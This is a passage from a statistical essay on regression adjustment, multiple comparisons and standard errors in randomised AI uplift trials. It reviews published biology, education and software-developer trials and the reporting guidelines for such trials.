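| Missing data | What to do about missing baseline scores and missing outcomes | Keep everyone in the assigned arm and report a range |
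| Unadjusted estimate | How to calculate it and where to show it | Difference in means for the same people, beside the adjusted estimate |

Missing baseline scores need a rule because regression software usually drops anyone who lacks a covariate. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates are then based on different groups of people. Lin found this problem in experiments published in leading economics journals. A simple rule is to fill in the average score of everyone who took the test. The filled-in value is the same in every arm, so in a large trial it does not bias the comparison. Lin also found that researchers in some papers had adjusted for covariates measured after treatment, which became clear only when Lin started to replicate the analysis.

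The plan also has to limit the number of comparisons. Three arms allow three pairwise comparisons, and if the arms are equal in size and the treatments have identical effects, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level gives at least one false positive about 12 per cent of the time. One solution is to fix the order of the comparisons in the plan and stop testing at the first that is not significant. Each test can then use the full 5 per cent level, because a false positive later in the order can occur only if every earlier test was significant.

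If the chance of being assigned AI assistance differs between strata, the unadjusted estimate should be a weighted average of the differences within strata, as Lin recommends.

For a trial with two AI models, X and Y, and an internet-only arm, the plan could read:

> We will randomly assign 150 novices individually, 50 each to the internet only, the internet plus model X, and the internet plus model Y. Graders who do not know which arm each person is in will score whatever that person has submitted by the deadline from 0 to 100, and this score is the outcome. We will estimate the average effect of assignment among all 150 people, including anyone who never opens the model. The only covariate is the score on a baseline test that we will give everyone before we draw the assignment. We will give anyone without a baseline score the average of the others' scores. We will regress the outcome on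 the arm indicators, the centred baseline score and their products, with HC3 standard errors. We will first compare Y with the internet only at the 5 per cent level. If that difference is significant, we will compare Y with X at the same level. The comparison of X with the internet only is descriptive. If any outcomes are missing, we will also report the lowest and highest estimates that could result from replacing them with scores between 0 and 100. We will show the difference in means for the same people beside each adjusted estimate. We will list every departure from this plan, with its date and reason.

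A plan is specific enough if another analyst could write the code from it. The team can check this by writing the code early and running it on made-up scores. Lin accepts unplanned secondary analyses, and even a change to the primary analysis for a compelling reason, as long as the researchers label them clearly.

### The order of results, and visible imbalance

Freedman ended his paper on experiments with several treatments with advice on reporting. Researchers should first show how well the arms balance, then compare the average outcomes or rates of everyone assigned to each arm. They should next report departures from the protocol, including crossovers to another arm, and then subgroup results. Comparing people by the treatment they received needs special justification. Regressions should come last, and researchers who rely on a regression that differs from the simple comparison should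 explain the difference.

With shared-slope adjustment, the gap between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates is easy to explain, because it equals exactly the slope times the covariate imbalance. If that product does not equal the gap, something else differs between the two analyses, such as the people in the sample.

Some statisticians object to treating the difference in means as the main result when the balance table shows that one arm started ahead. Lin cites Senn, and Cox and Reid, who argue that inference should be conditional on the imbalance. This means averaging only over assignments with a similar imbalance, and the difference in means is biased over those assignments. Lin thinks it would be "a bit Panglossian" to reassure someone with two visibly unequal arms that the estimate is unbiased over all possible assignments.

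In the illustrative trial, with 50 people in each arm, the unadjusted 95 per cent interval covers the true effect in about 96 per cent of all assignments. Its coverage is 98 per cent when the arms have equal mean skill, but only 90 per cent when their mean skill differs by 0.4. A difference at least that large occurs in about one trial in 20. The interval from the regression with separate slopes has about 95 per cent coverage in each case.

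Freedman worried that inference conditional on the assignment might depend strongly on the model. This objection is serious when an analyst conditions on the whole assignment, because Neyman's model then contains no randomness. It is weaker when the analyst conditions only on the imbalance in one baseline test, because many possible assignments remain to average over.

Visible imbalance is therefore a good reason to adjust, but a poor way to choose covariates. If a balance table lists ten unrelated characteristics, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one differs significantly between the arms at the 5 per cent level, and deciding afterwards which gaps matter lets researchers try different specifications until one gives a favourable result. A better approach is to name in advance the covariates likely to predict the outcome and adjust for them however the assignment turns out. If there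 is a large gap in a covariate the plan omitted, researchers can add a secondary analysis. The statistician John Tukey saw guarding against a fluke assignment as the main purpose of adjustment in a randomised trial.

### What guidance for AI trials covers

Published guidance for uplift trials gives researchers little help with these choices. Only two of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* (May 2026) mention covariates in the analysis. Number 33 recommends baseline task performance as a covariate, collected before randomisation with a time stamp. Number 29 calls for checks that the result survives "different covariate adjustments". Neither discusses shared or separate slopes or recommends a standard error for the adjusted estimate. A researcher could follow both and still use a shared slope with the default standard error in a trial with very unequal arms.

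Other guidelines in the set do limit specification search, by having researchers register the protocol and analysis plan, name one primary outcome, analyse people by assigned arm, and report balance. They also set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. In the example with 16 regressions, the stricter threshold would cut the false-positive rate from over 14 per cent to about 2 per cent, still nearly four times the nominal 0.5 per cent.

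The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Without adjustment, a trial of 110 people in two equal arms would detect an effect of 0.4 about 55 per cent of the time at the 0.05 level, but only 24 per cent at 0.005. Adjusting for a baseline test that explains 30 per cent of the variation in the outcome would raise the detection rate at 0.005 to 38 per cent. Researchers who adopt the stricter threshold therefore have more reason to plan a good adjustment.

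Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in mid-2025 and sorted the problems they reported into nine challenges, including measurement, recruitment and participants' uneven skill with AI. They left out the category that covers statistical estimation because the reported problems concerned how to define, identify and generalise effects. The estimates could still have been unsound, since an analyst gets no warning when a standard error is wrong. The study's nine solutions include post-hoc analysis, which needs to be labelled as clearly as any other unplanned result.

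*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations. The criteria apply to benchmarks, which test a model without human participants. An appendix gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies and refers researchers to established guidance from medicine and economics, including the CONSORT checklist for reporting trials and the American Economic Association's trial registry. It also advises them to record participants' education, scientific background and AI experience, partly so they can control for these in the analysis, and to be clear about what a small sample can and cannot show.

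Two of the benchmark criteria would suit uplift trials as well. The first is that developers should state which results would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they set those thresholds. The second is that they should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body and publishing its statement. A team that cannot publish its analysis plan for security reasons could deposit it with such a body before the trial starts.

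### Whether uplift studies should test hypotheses at all

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject much of this framework. They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They also argue that regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They think a study should instead record in detail what people do at each stage of a task, and treat those observations as no less important than the success rates.

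Their argument comes from a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model completed all three days of work, compared with one without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.52, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about −16 to 73 percentage points. Even five successes against none would give a p-value of 0.008, above the 0.005 threshold.

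The observations were more informative because they led to an idea that a comparison of success rates would not have produced. In earlier trial runs, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers could hinder misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

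They also offer a rule for sample size: divide 1 by the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1 per cent, the attacker makes about 100 attempts on average, so the AI arm should have at least 100 people. The aim is to see successes that occur about 1 per cent of the time. However, 100 people would have only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such success, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 300 people. The researchers also could not attribute a success to AI without knowing how often people succeed without it.

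In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the 153-person laboratory trial argues the opposite from experience. The trial found no significant effect on completing the core tasks. This surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of current risk. The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, so decision-makers will have a baseline if a later trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points. The researcher also values predictions registered in advance because they show how far a result should change people's minds.

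The variation that Romero-Severson and colleagues describe is a reason to recruit more people, not to stop comparing the arms. Random assignment prevents differences in aptitude from biasing the comparison, and the standard error accounts for the noise they add. A developer also has to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, which is a yes-or-no choice even if the evidence is a matter of degree.

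Romero-Severson and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to treating significance as the main result. A trial can miss significance because access has little effect or because the trial is too small, and in the second case the result gives no reassurance about a dangerous capability. Researchers should therefore specify in the plan the smallest effect that would change the decision, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Observing how participants use the models also helps researchers interpret the result, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether people left part of the models' capability unused. The METR post reports that 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although images might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments.

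## Does the problem affect published uplift trials?

Freedman's theorems apply only if the analyst fits a regression, and the largest public uplift trial in biology did not use one for its main result. Researchers did fit regressions in several other trials, but there the choice between a shared slope and separate slopes matters less than how they assigned people, how many separate units they assigned, and whether AI access could have changed the variables they adjusted for.

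### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Hong and colleagues' trial had 77 people in an arm with AI models and 76 in an internet-only arm. An independent statistician randomised participants separately in the morning and afternoon sessions, with an even chance of each arm. Everyone entered the trial at once, so the chance of access did not depend on when someone joined, even though two new models were released during the eight weeks. The releases only mean that the treatment was access to whatever models three companies offered between June and August 2025.

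Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the primary outcome. The difference is −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −9.9 to 6.9; one-sided Fisher test, p = 0.759). This analysis has no covariate, so there is no slope to estimate and no Freedman bias. The test doesn't account for which of the two sessions people were in, but that should hardly matter because each session had an even split between the arms.

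The team had first registered a test that relies on a large-sample approximation. Because so few people were succeeding, they switched to Fisher's test in a second plan, registered after the trial began but before anyone saw results by arm. Both plans specified a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit of AI but not a harm. A one-sided threshold of 0.05 is as lenient as a two-sided threshold of 0.10. The best result for AI was on the cell culture task, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The one-sided p-value for this result is 0.059, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1.

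The cell culture result becomes significant (p = 0.025) if the analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The two arms lost similar numbers (13 with AI and 12 without), but similar dropout does not rule out bias, so p = 0.059 is the safer figure.

Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They are right about the risk ratio, whose interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, but the trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. Forecasters had predicted a rise from 12 to 27 per cent, or 15 points, and the upper limit of the interval for the difference is 6.9 points. The trial therefore rules out the effect the forecasters expected, at least for these novices and these models.

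### Why the same outcome gave 0.79 and 1.32

The raw risk ratio for completing all three core tasks is 0.79, which slightly favours the internet-only arm. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same outcome (95 per cent credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The table shows where the extra information came from.

| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio |
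|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

The raw ratio uses only the nine people in the last row. If one success had been in the AI arm instead of the other arm, the ratio would have been 1.23. The model uses all 279 successes on the five separate tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of the five.

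More people succeeded at virus production with AI (14) than without (9). Participants could try this task only after succeeding at cell culture, so these 23 people had completed two of the three core tasks. But only 4 of the 14 with AI had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9 without. The reversal depends entirely on these 23 people. A Fisher test comparing the two proportions gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.38, so chance could easily explain the difference.

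Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives a simpler explanation. It says the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so with so few successes one or two lucky participants can swing the result. It is right about luck, but the multiplication works only if success on one task is unrelated to success on the others. Multiplying the success rates in the table predicts 1.5 completions with AI and 0.9 without, but the actual numbers were 4 and 5. Participants who succeeded on one task were evidently more likely to succeed on the others, partly because some people were better at laboratory work in general and partly because one task was a condition for another.

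The Bayesian model gives each participant a general skill level that affects all five tasks. It also gives each task its own AI effect, modelled as drawn from a common distribution. Estimating the five effects together moves each estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling. This raises the estimated effect on cloning, which was negative in the raw data, towards the positive effects on the other tasks. Hong and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate how many people in each arm would complete all three core tasks.

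A small part of the gap arises because the reported ratio of 1.32 is the mean of a skewed distribution. A median of about 1.27 would be consistent with both the interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and the model's 78 per cent probability of a ratio above 1.

Partial pooling assumes that AI has similar effects on all five tasks. Random assignment does not justify that assumption, and the trial gives a reason to doubt it. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Pooling therefore raises the estimate for cloning, the task on which the AI models gave the worst help, and nobody can complete the core sequence without it. The data also gave little reason to prefer pooling. In cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results that were not used to fit it, the pooled model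 scored −309.0 and a version with separate effects scored −310.8. Models without participant skill scored much worse, at about −363 and −365.

The raw ratio should therefore remain the main result, and 1.32 is a reasonable guess for someone who believes that AI helps about equally with different tasks. Active Site's public summary mixes the two. It gives the completion rates of 5 and 7 per cent, followed by a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the Bayesian model, while the interval for the ratio of the two completion rates starts at 0.24.

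The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the four main tasks, but the steps are not independent. The people who reach a later step are a subset of those who reached the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through. The count is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, which would be overwhelming.

### Baseline surveys taken after assignment

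Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI depended on participants' skill or experience, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each characteristic, the table gives the odds ratio with AI divided by the odds ratio without it. A value below 1 means that AI helped people more if they had less of the characteristic.

| Characteristic (per standard deviation) | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval | p-value |
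|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of the tests is significant, but the intervals are too wide to show that the effect is the same for everyone. For biology experience, the data are compatible with anything from a two-thirds fall to a one-third rise in the odds ratio for AI with each standard deviation of experience.

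The timing of the measurements is also a problem. According to the trial's design diagram, the "baseline" surveys took place at the fifth session, after the AI arm had already had access for up to four sessions of four hours. The reasoning test came at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 people took it. Four sessions with AI models are unlikely to change what people report about past laboratory work, but they could easily change how people rate their own experience with AI, which is the characteristic with the lowest p-value.

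Participants in the two arms gave similar answers in the surveys. On a scale of willingness to use AI models, for example, the averages were 3.8 with AI and 3.9 without, a difference of 0.075 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval for the difference extends to about 0.4 standard deviations, so access may still have changed the answers. The main result is unaffected because it does not use the surveys.

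The team could easily have avoided the problem by giving participants the surveys and the reasoning test at the four-hour class on using AI models, which everyone attended before assignment. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture, or about 15 percentage points. A covariate that strong explains about 10 per cent of the variation and would lower the standard error by about 5 per cent, as much as recruiting 17 more people. According to METR, the whole trial cost 1.9 million dollars.

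The published figures also show roughly how far adjustment could have moved the result. People in the AI arm who took the reasoning test scored 0.09 standard deviations below those in the other arm. Correcting for that gap would raise the estimated effect on cell culture from 13.6 to about 15 points, a change of about a sixth of a standard error. For the primary outcome, success was so rare that a covariate with the same odds ratio would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation, so adjusting for it would have added almost no precision.

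### Ten people who alternated between conditions

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, combined two designs in one study of computer-based biology questions. Ten people without a science background answered questions from six benchmarks, with AI on some questions and only the internet on others. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds worked on longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

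Based on the planned number of people per question, the ten people who alternated between conditions supplied nearly nine-tenths of the answers. A spreadsheet gave each person a starting condition, and the order was fixed after that. People worked on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed questions. This procedure doesn't ensure that the questions people answered with AI were as hard as those they answered without it. On most benchmarks two people answered each question, but on one benchmark only one person did, so the answers with and without AI there were to different questions.

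Alternation largely cancels differences in ability, as in other trials that vary the condition within people, and slow changes over the two months affect both conditions almost equally. If people improve with practice, though, alternation slightly favours AI for anyone who starts without it, because each question with AI comes one question after the matching question without it. Starting half the people in each condition would cancel that advantage.

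Even if a coin had decided each person's starting condition, this part of the study would have had only ten coin flips, and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, no matter how many questions each person answered. Neyman's model would then treat each person's whole sequence of questions as one unit.

After the first question, every question without AI also came straight after one with it. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" as the difference between how people perform without help after always having had it and how they would perform if they had never had it. Suppose AI adds 10 points compared with never having used it, but using it teaches people enough to score 2 points more on the next question without it. The alternating design would then estimate an effect of 8 points. If people instead make less effort when the AI model is taken away, the estimate would be too high. Wang and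 Baiocchi cite an experiment in which a judge received algorithmic advice on randomly chosen cases. The researchers found no sign that advice on one case affected later ones, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

The randomly assigned group gave mixed results. On the longest task, people with AI scored 0.534 on average and people without it scored 0.582. Everyone received the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for AI to add. On one of three coding tasks, the average scores were 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. AI also helped on another, and nobody in either condition scored on the third. Random assignment makes these comparisons unbiased, but they are imprecise because each task had only about 15 people.

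### What the figure of 4.16 measures

The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so it was about 3.5 times as high with AI.

When Zhang and colleagues report these rates, they say only that they adjusted "for variability" and don't name the regression. They describe their methods more fully for a separate analysis of what participants wrote. In that analysis, they used logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with a random effect for each person and each question, and switched to simpler models when it failed to fit. If the headline figure of 4.16 comes from a similar regression, it is the odds ratio for a given person answering a given question. The odds ratio across all the answers would be smaller, as in Freedman's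 analysis of logistic regression.

An invented example shows how much smaller the overall odds ratio can be than the odds ratio for a typical person and question. Suppose a typical person has a 5 per cent chance of answering a typical question correctly without AI and an 18 per cent chance with it, an odds ratio of 4.16. Suppose also that differences between people and questions spread the log odds with a standard deviation of 1.5. Average accuracy across all people and questions then rises from about 10 to 25 per cent. The overall odds ratio is 3.0 and accuracy rises by a factor of 2.5, although the gain of 15 percentage points is slightly larger than the 13 points in the typical case.

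The raw scores fit this reading. Without AI, the average score was 0.051 on one benchmark, 0.104 on another, and higher still on two of the longer tasks. The adjusted rate of 5 per cent is therefore near the bottom of the reported range. We would expect this if the rate is a prediction for a typical question, because a few easier questions raise the average.

The width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.245 for the log odds ratio. Since most of the information comes from ten people, it would be better to take the multiplier from a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom than from the normal distribution. That would widen the interval to about 2.4 to 7.2. The standard error would have to be 2.6 times as large for this wider interval to reach an odds ratio of 1.

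The evidence that AI helped with these questions is therefore strong, and a different standard error is unlikely to overturn it. But the estimated size of the effect depends on an unspecified regression and on data that were mostly not randomised. Neither Freedman's theorems nor Lin's apply to the pooled figure. Only the separate results for the 47 people provide an estimate that random assignment justifies.

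### Thirteen classes in a four-arm trial

A four-arm trial with regression adjustment comes closest to the case Freedman worried about. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year university students a business problem. Some students had ChatGPT, some had a short training in causal reasoning beforehand, some had both and some had neither. Master's students rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition it came from.

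| Arm | Students | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 249 | 3 |
| Reasoning training | 256 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 197 | 3 |
| Both | 351 | 4 |

Without controls, ChatGPT raised the average rating by 0.834 points, from about 2.1. With controls, the estimate was 0.862. The regression uses the same slopes for all four arms, so the adjustment to the comparison between ChatGPT and neither also depends on the other two arms, which contain more than half of the students.

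Freedman's formula suggests that this did little harm. Suppose a covariate's slope is a quarter as large for students with ChatGPT as for students without it, which is roughly the pattern Cruces and colleagues found for education in Argentina. If the researchers had assigned students individually, the shared slope would be 0.61 times the slope without ChatGPT, and the best slope for this comparison would be 0.58 times that slope. The two are close because half of the students in the other arms also had ChatGPT. The small gap between 0.834 and 0.862 is also reassuring.

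The researchers' method of choosing controls is less sound. They adjusted for the characteristics that failed a balance check, so their choice of controls depended on the random assignment. In this trial, that choice changed the estimate by only 3 per cent.

The standard error is a bigger concern, because the researchers assigned whole classes, 13 in all, with an average of 81 students each. Asirvatham and colleagues use clustered standard errors, but they list class, mother tongue and type of high school as the clustering variables. If each combination forms its own cluster, one class can be split into four clusters, and the formula treats classmates in different clusters as independent even though they shared a teacher and a room.

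This could make the standard errors much too small. Suppose the ratings of two students in the same class have a correlation of 0.05, and the combinations divide each class into four equal clusters of about 20. The correct variance is about 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5 times what it would be if the students were independent. Using the finer clusters gives a variance only 1 + 19 × 0.05, or about 2, times as large, so the standard error would be 37 per cent too small. With a correlation of 0.02, it would be 27 per cent too small.

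The researchers report that the effect of ChatGPT is significant at the 1 per cent level. The estimate compares three ChatGPT classes with three classes that had neither treatment, one pair in each of three degree programmes. Swapping the labels within pairs gives only 2³ = 8 possible assignments, so a two-sided randomisation test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. A t-test on the three differences between paired classes would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the standard deviation of those differences were below 0.34 points, and at the 1 per cent level only if it were below 0.15.

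Using all 13 classes helps. Under the hypothesis that ChatGPT made no difference to anyone, with or without the training, there are 96 ways to reassign it while keeping the training as it was, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. A regression on the 13 class averages, with indicators for the programmes and treatments, would leave 7 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.4. An effect of 0.83 points on a five-point scale is probably large enough to remain statistically significant. The trained students also seem to have gained about as much from ChatGPT as the untrained ones, which partly replicates the result in other classes.

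The smaller effects are much less certain. In the abstract of the discussion-paper version, Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that for each outcome at least one treatment helps "and neither harms it". But the estimated effect of reasoning training on the ratings was slightly negative, and comparing three classes with three others cannot rule out a modest harm. The absence of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that neither treatment does harm.

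The estimated interaction between the two treatments is also vulnerable to an imbalance between programmes. Two of the four classes that received both treatments came from the management programme, compared with one of the three in each other arm. If management students score 0.3 points lower than the rest, this imbalance lowers the average for the combined arm by about 0.05 points relative to the other arms. Adding programme indicators to the regression would correct this, provided the treatment effects do not also differ between programmes.

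### A regression that removes part of the effect

Asirvatham and colleagues also added features of the students' answers to the regression, such as the number of ideas, the coherence of the argument and sentence length. They used a lasso, a method that selects controls automatically from a long list. As they lengthened the list, the estimated effect of ChatGPT fell from 0.862 to 0.490, then 0.448 and finally 0.362. They describe the part that remains as about half, and take it as evidence that ChatGPT improved the substance of the answers as well as the writing.

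All these features arise after assignment, and ChatGPT changed several of them. The later regressions therefore do not estimate the effect of access, and they do not clearly isolate an effect on substance either. Among students whose answers contain the same number of ideas, those without ChatGPT had to think of all the ideas themselves, so they are probably abler or more motivated than those who had it. The regression could therefore understate ChatGPT's effect beyond the number of ideas. If the list omits some aspect of style that raters like, the remaining effect could equally be partly cosmetic.

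The lasso's estimate for reasoning training has the same problem. It turns from negative to positive once the regression includes the text features, but this does not show that training would have helped if raters had valued its results differently, because the students who reasoned this way without training were not a random group. The estimate of 0.834 has the clearest meaning of all these, and 0.862 is close enough to support it.

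### Developers and very small trials

Regression adjustment is safer in METR's 2025 trial of software developers. The trial had 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, and a random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The analysts regressed log completion time on AI access and the developer's own forecast of how long the task would take. Developers made this forecast before the draw, so it cannot depend on the assignment, and it measures something close to the outcome.

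Tasks that developers expect to take longer should take longer with or without AI, so both slopes are positive. The two conditions also had similar numbers of tasks, so the earlier rule for two arms implies that a shared slope cannot reduce precision in a large trial. The leading term of Freedman's bias is very small because it is divided by the number of tasks.

Three other statistical issues matter more in this trial. The first is which summary of the slowdown to use, 19 or 24 per cent. The second is whether working with AI on some tasks changed how the developers worked on the others, as in the alternating biology study. Randomly assigning tasks makes it harder for the order of the work to favour one condition, but it does not remove this carry-over. The third is that the 246 tasks come from only 16 people, so the result is weaker evidence about other developers than a reader might assume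 from the number of tasks.

AI companies' own trials have often been much smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and that this contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

With eight people in two equal arms, there are 70 possible assignments, and the smallest two-sided p-value from a randomisation test is 0.029. Adjustment improves precision only if the covariate explains more than about 20 per cent of the variation, because estimating its slope adds variance. Freedman's bias matters most in a trial of this size, although it may still be modest. In the earlier example with curved effects, the formula gives a bias of 0.75 points with eight people, against a standard error of about 8.5. But the formula leaves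 out terms that can be large in tiny trials, as in Freedman's six-person example. It is better to report the difference in means and the individual scores than an adjusted estimate.

### Verdicts

| Trial | Unit of assignment | Main analysis | Does Freedman's critique change the result? | Larger concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology, 153 novices | Person, two equal arms | Unadjusted, exact test | No, there is no regression | Only nine successes; the figure of 1.32 depends on a model |
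| Biology questions, 10 people alternating | None at random; fixed alternation | Odds ratio from an unspecified model | The theorems do not apply | No random assignment, and carry-over between questions |
| Longer biology tasks, 47 people | Person, two conditions | Average scores for each task | No, if readers use the raw averages | About 15 people per task |
| ChatGPT and reasoning training, 1,053 students | Class, four arms | Shared slopes, clustered standard errors | Probably not; 0.834 raw and 0.862 adjusted | Only 13 classes, and later regressions that control for effects of ChatGPT |
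| METR's developer trial, 246 tasks | Task, within 16 developers | Log time, adjusted for forecasts | Very unlikely | Choice of time summary, and carry-over between tasks |
| Trials with 8 to 10 people | Usually the person | Varies | It could, if the analyst adjusts | Too few people for a precise estimate by any method |
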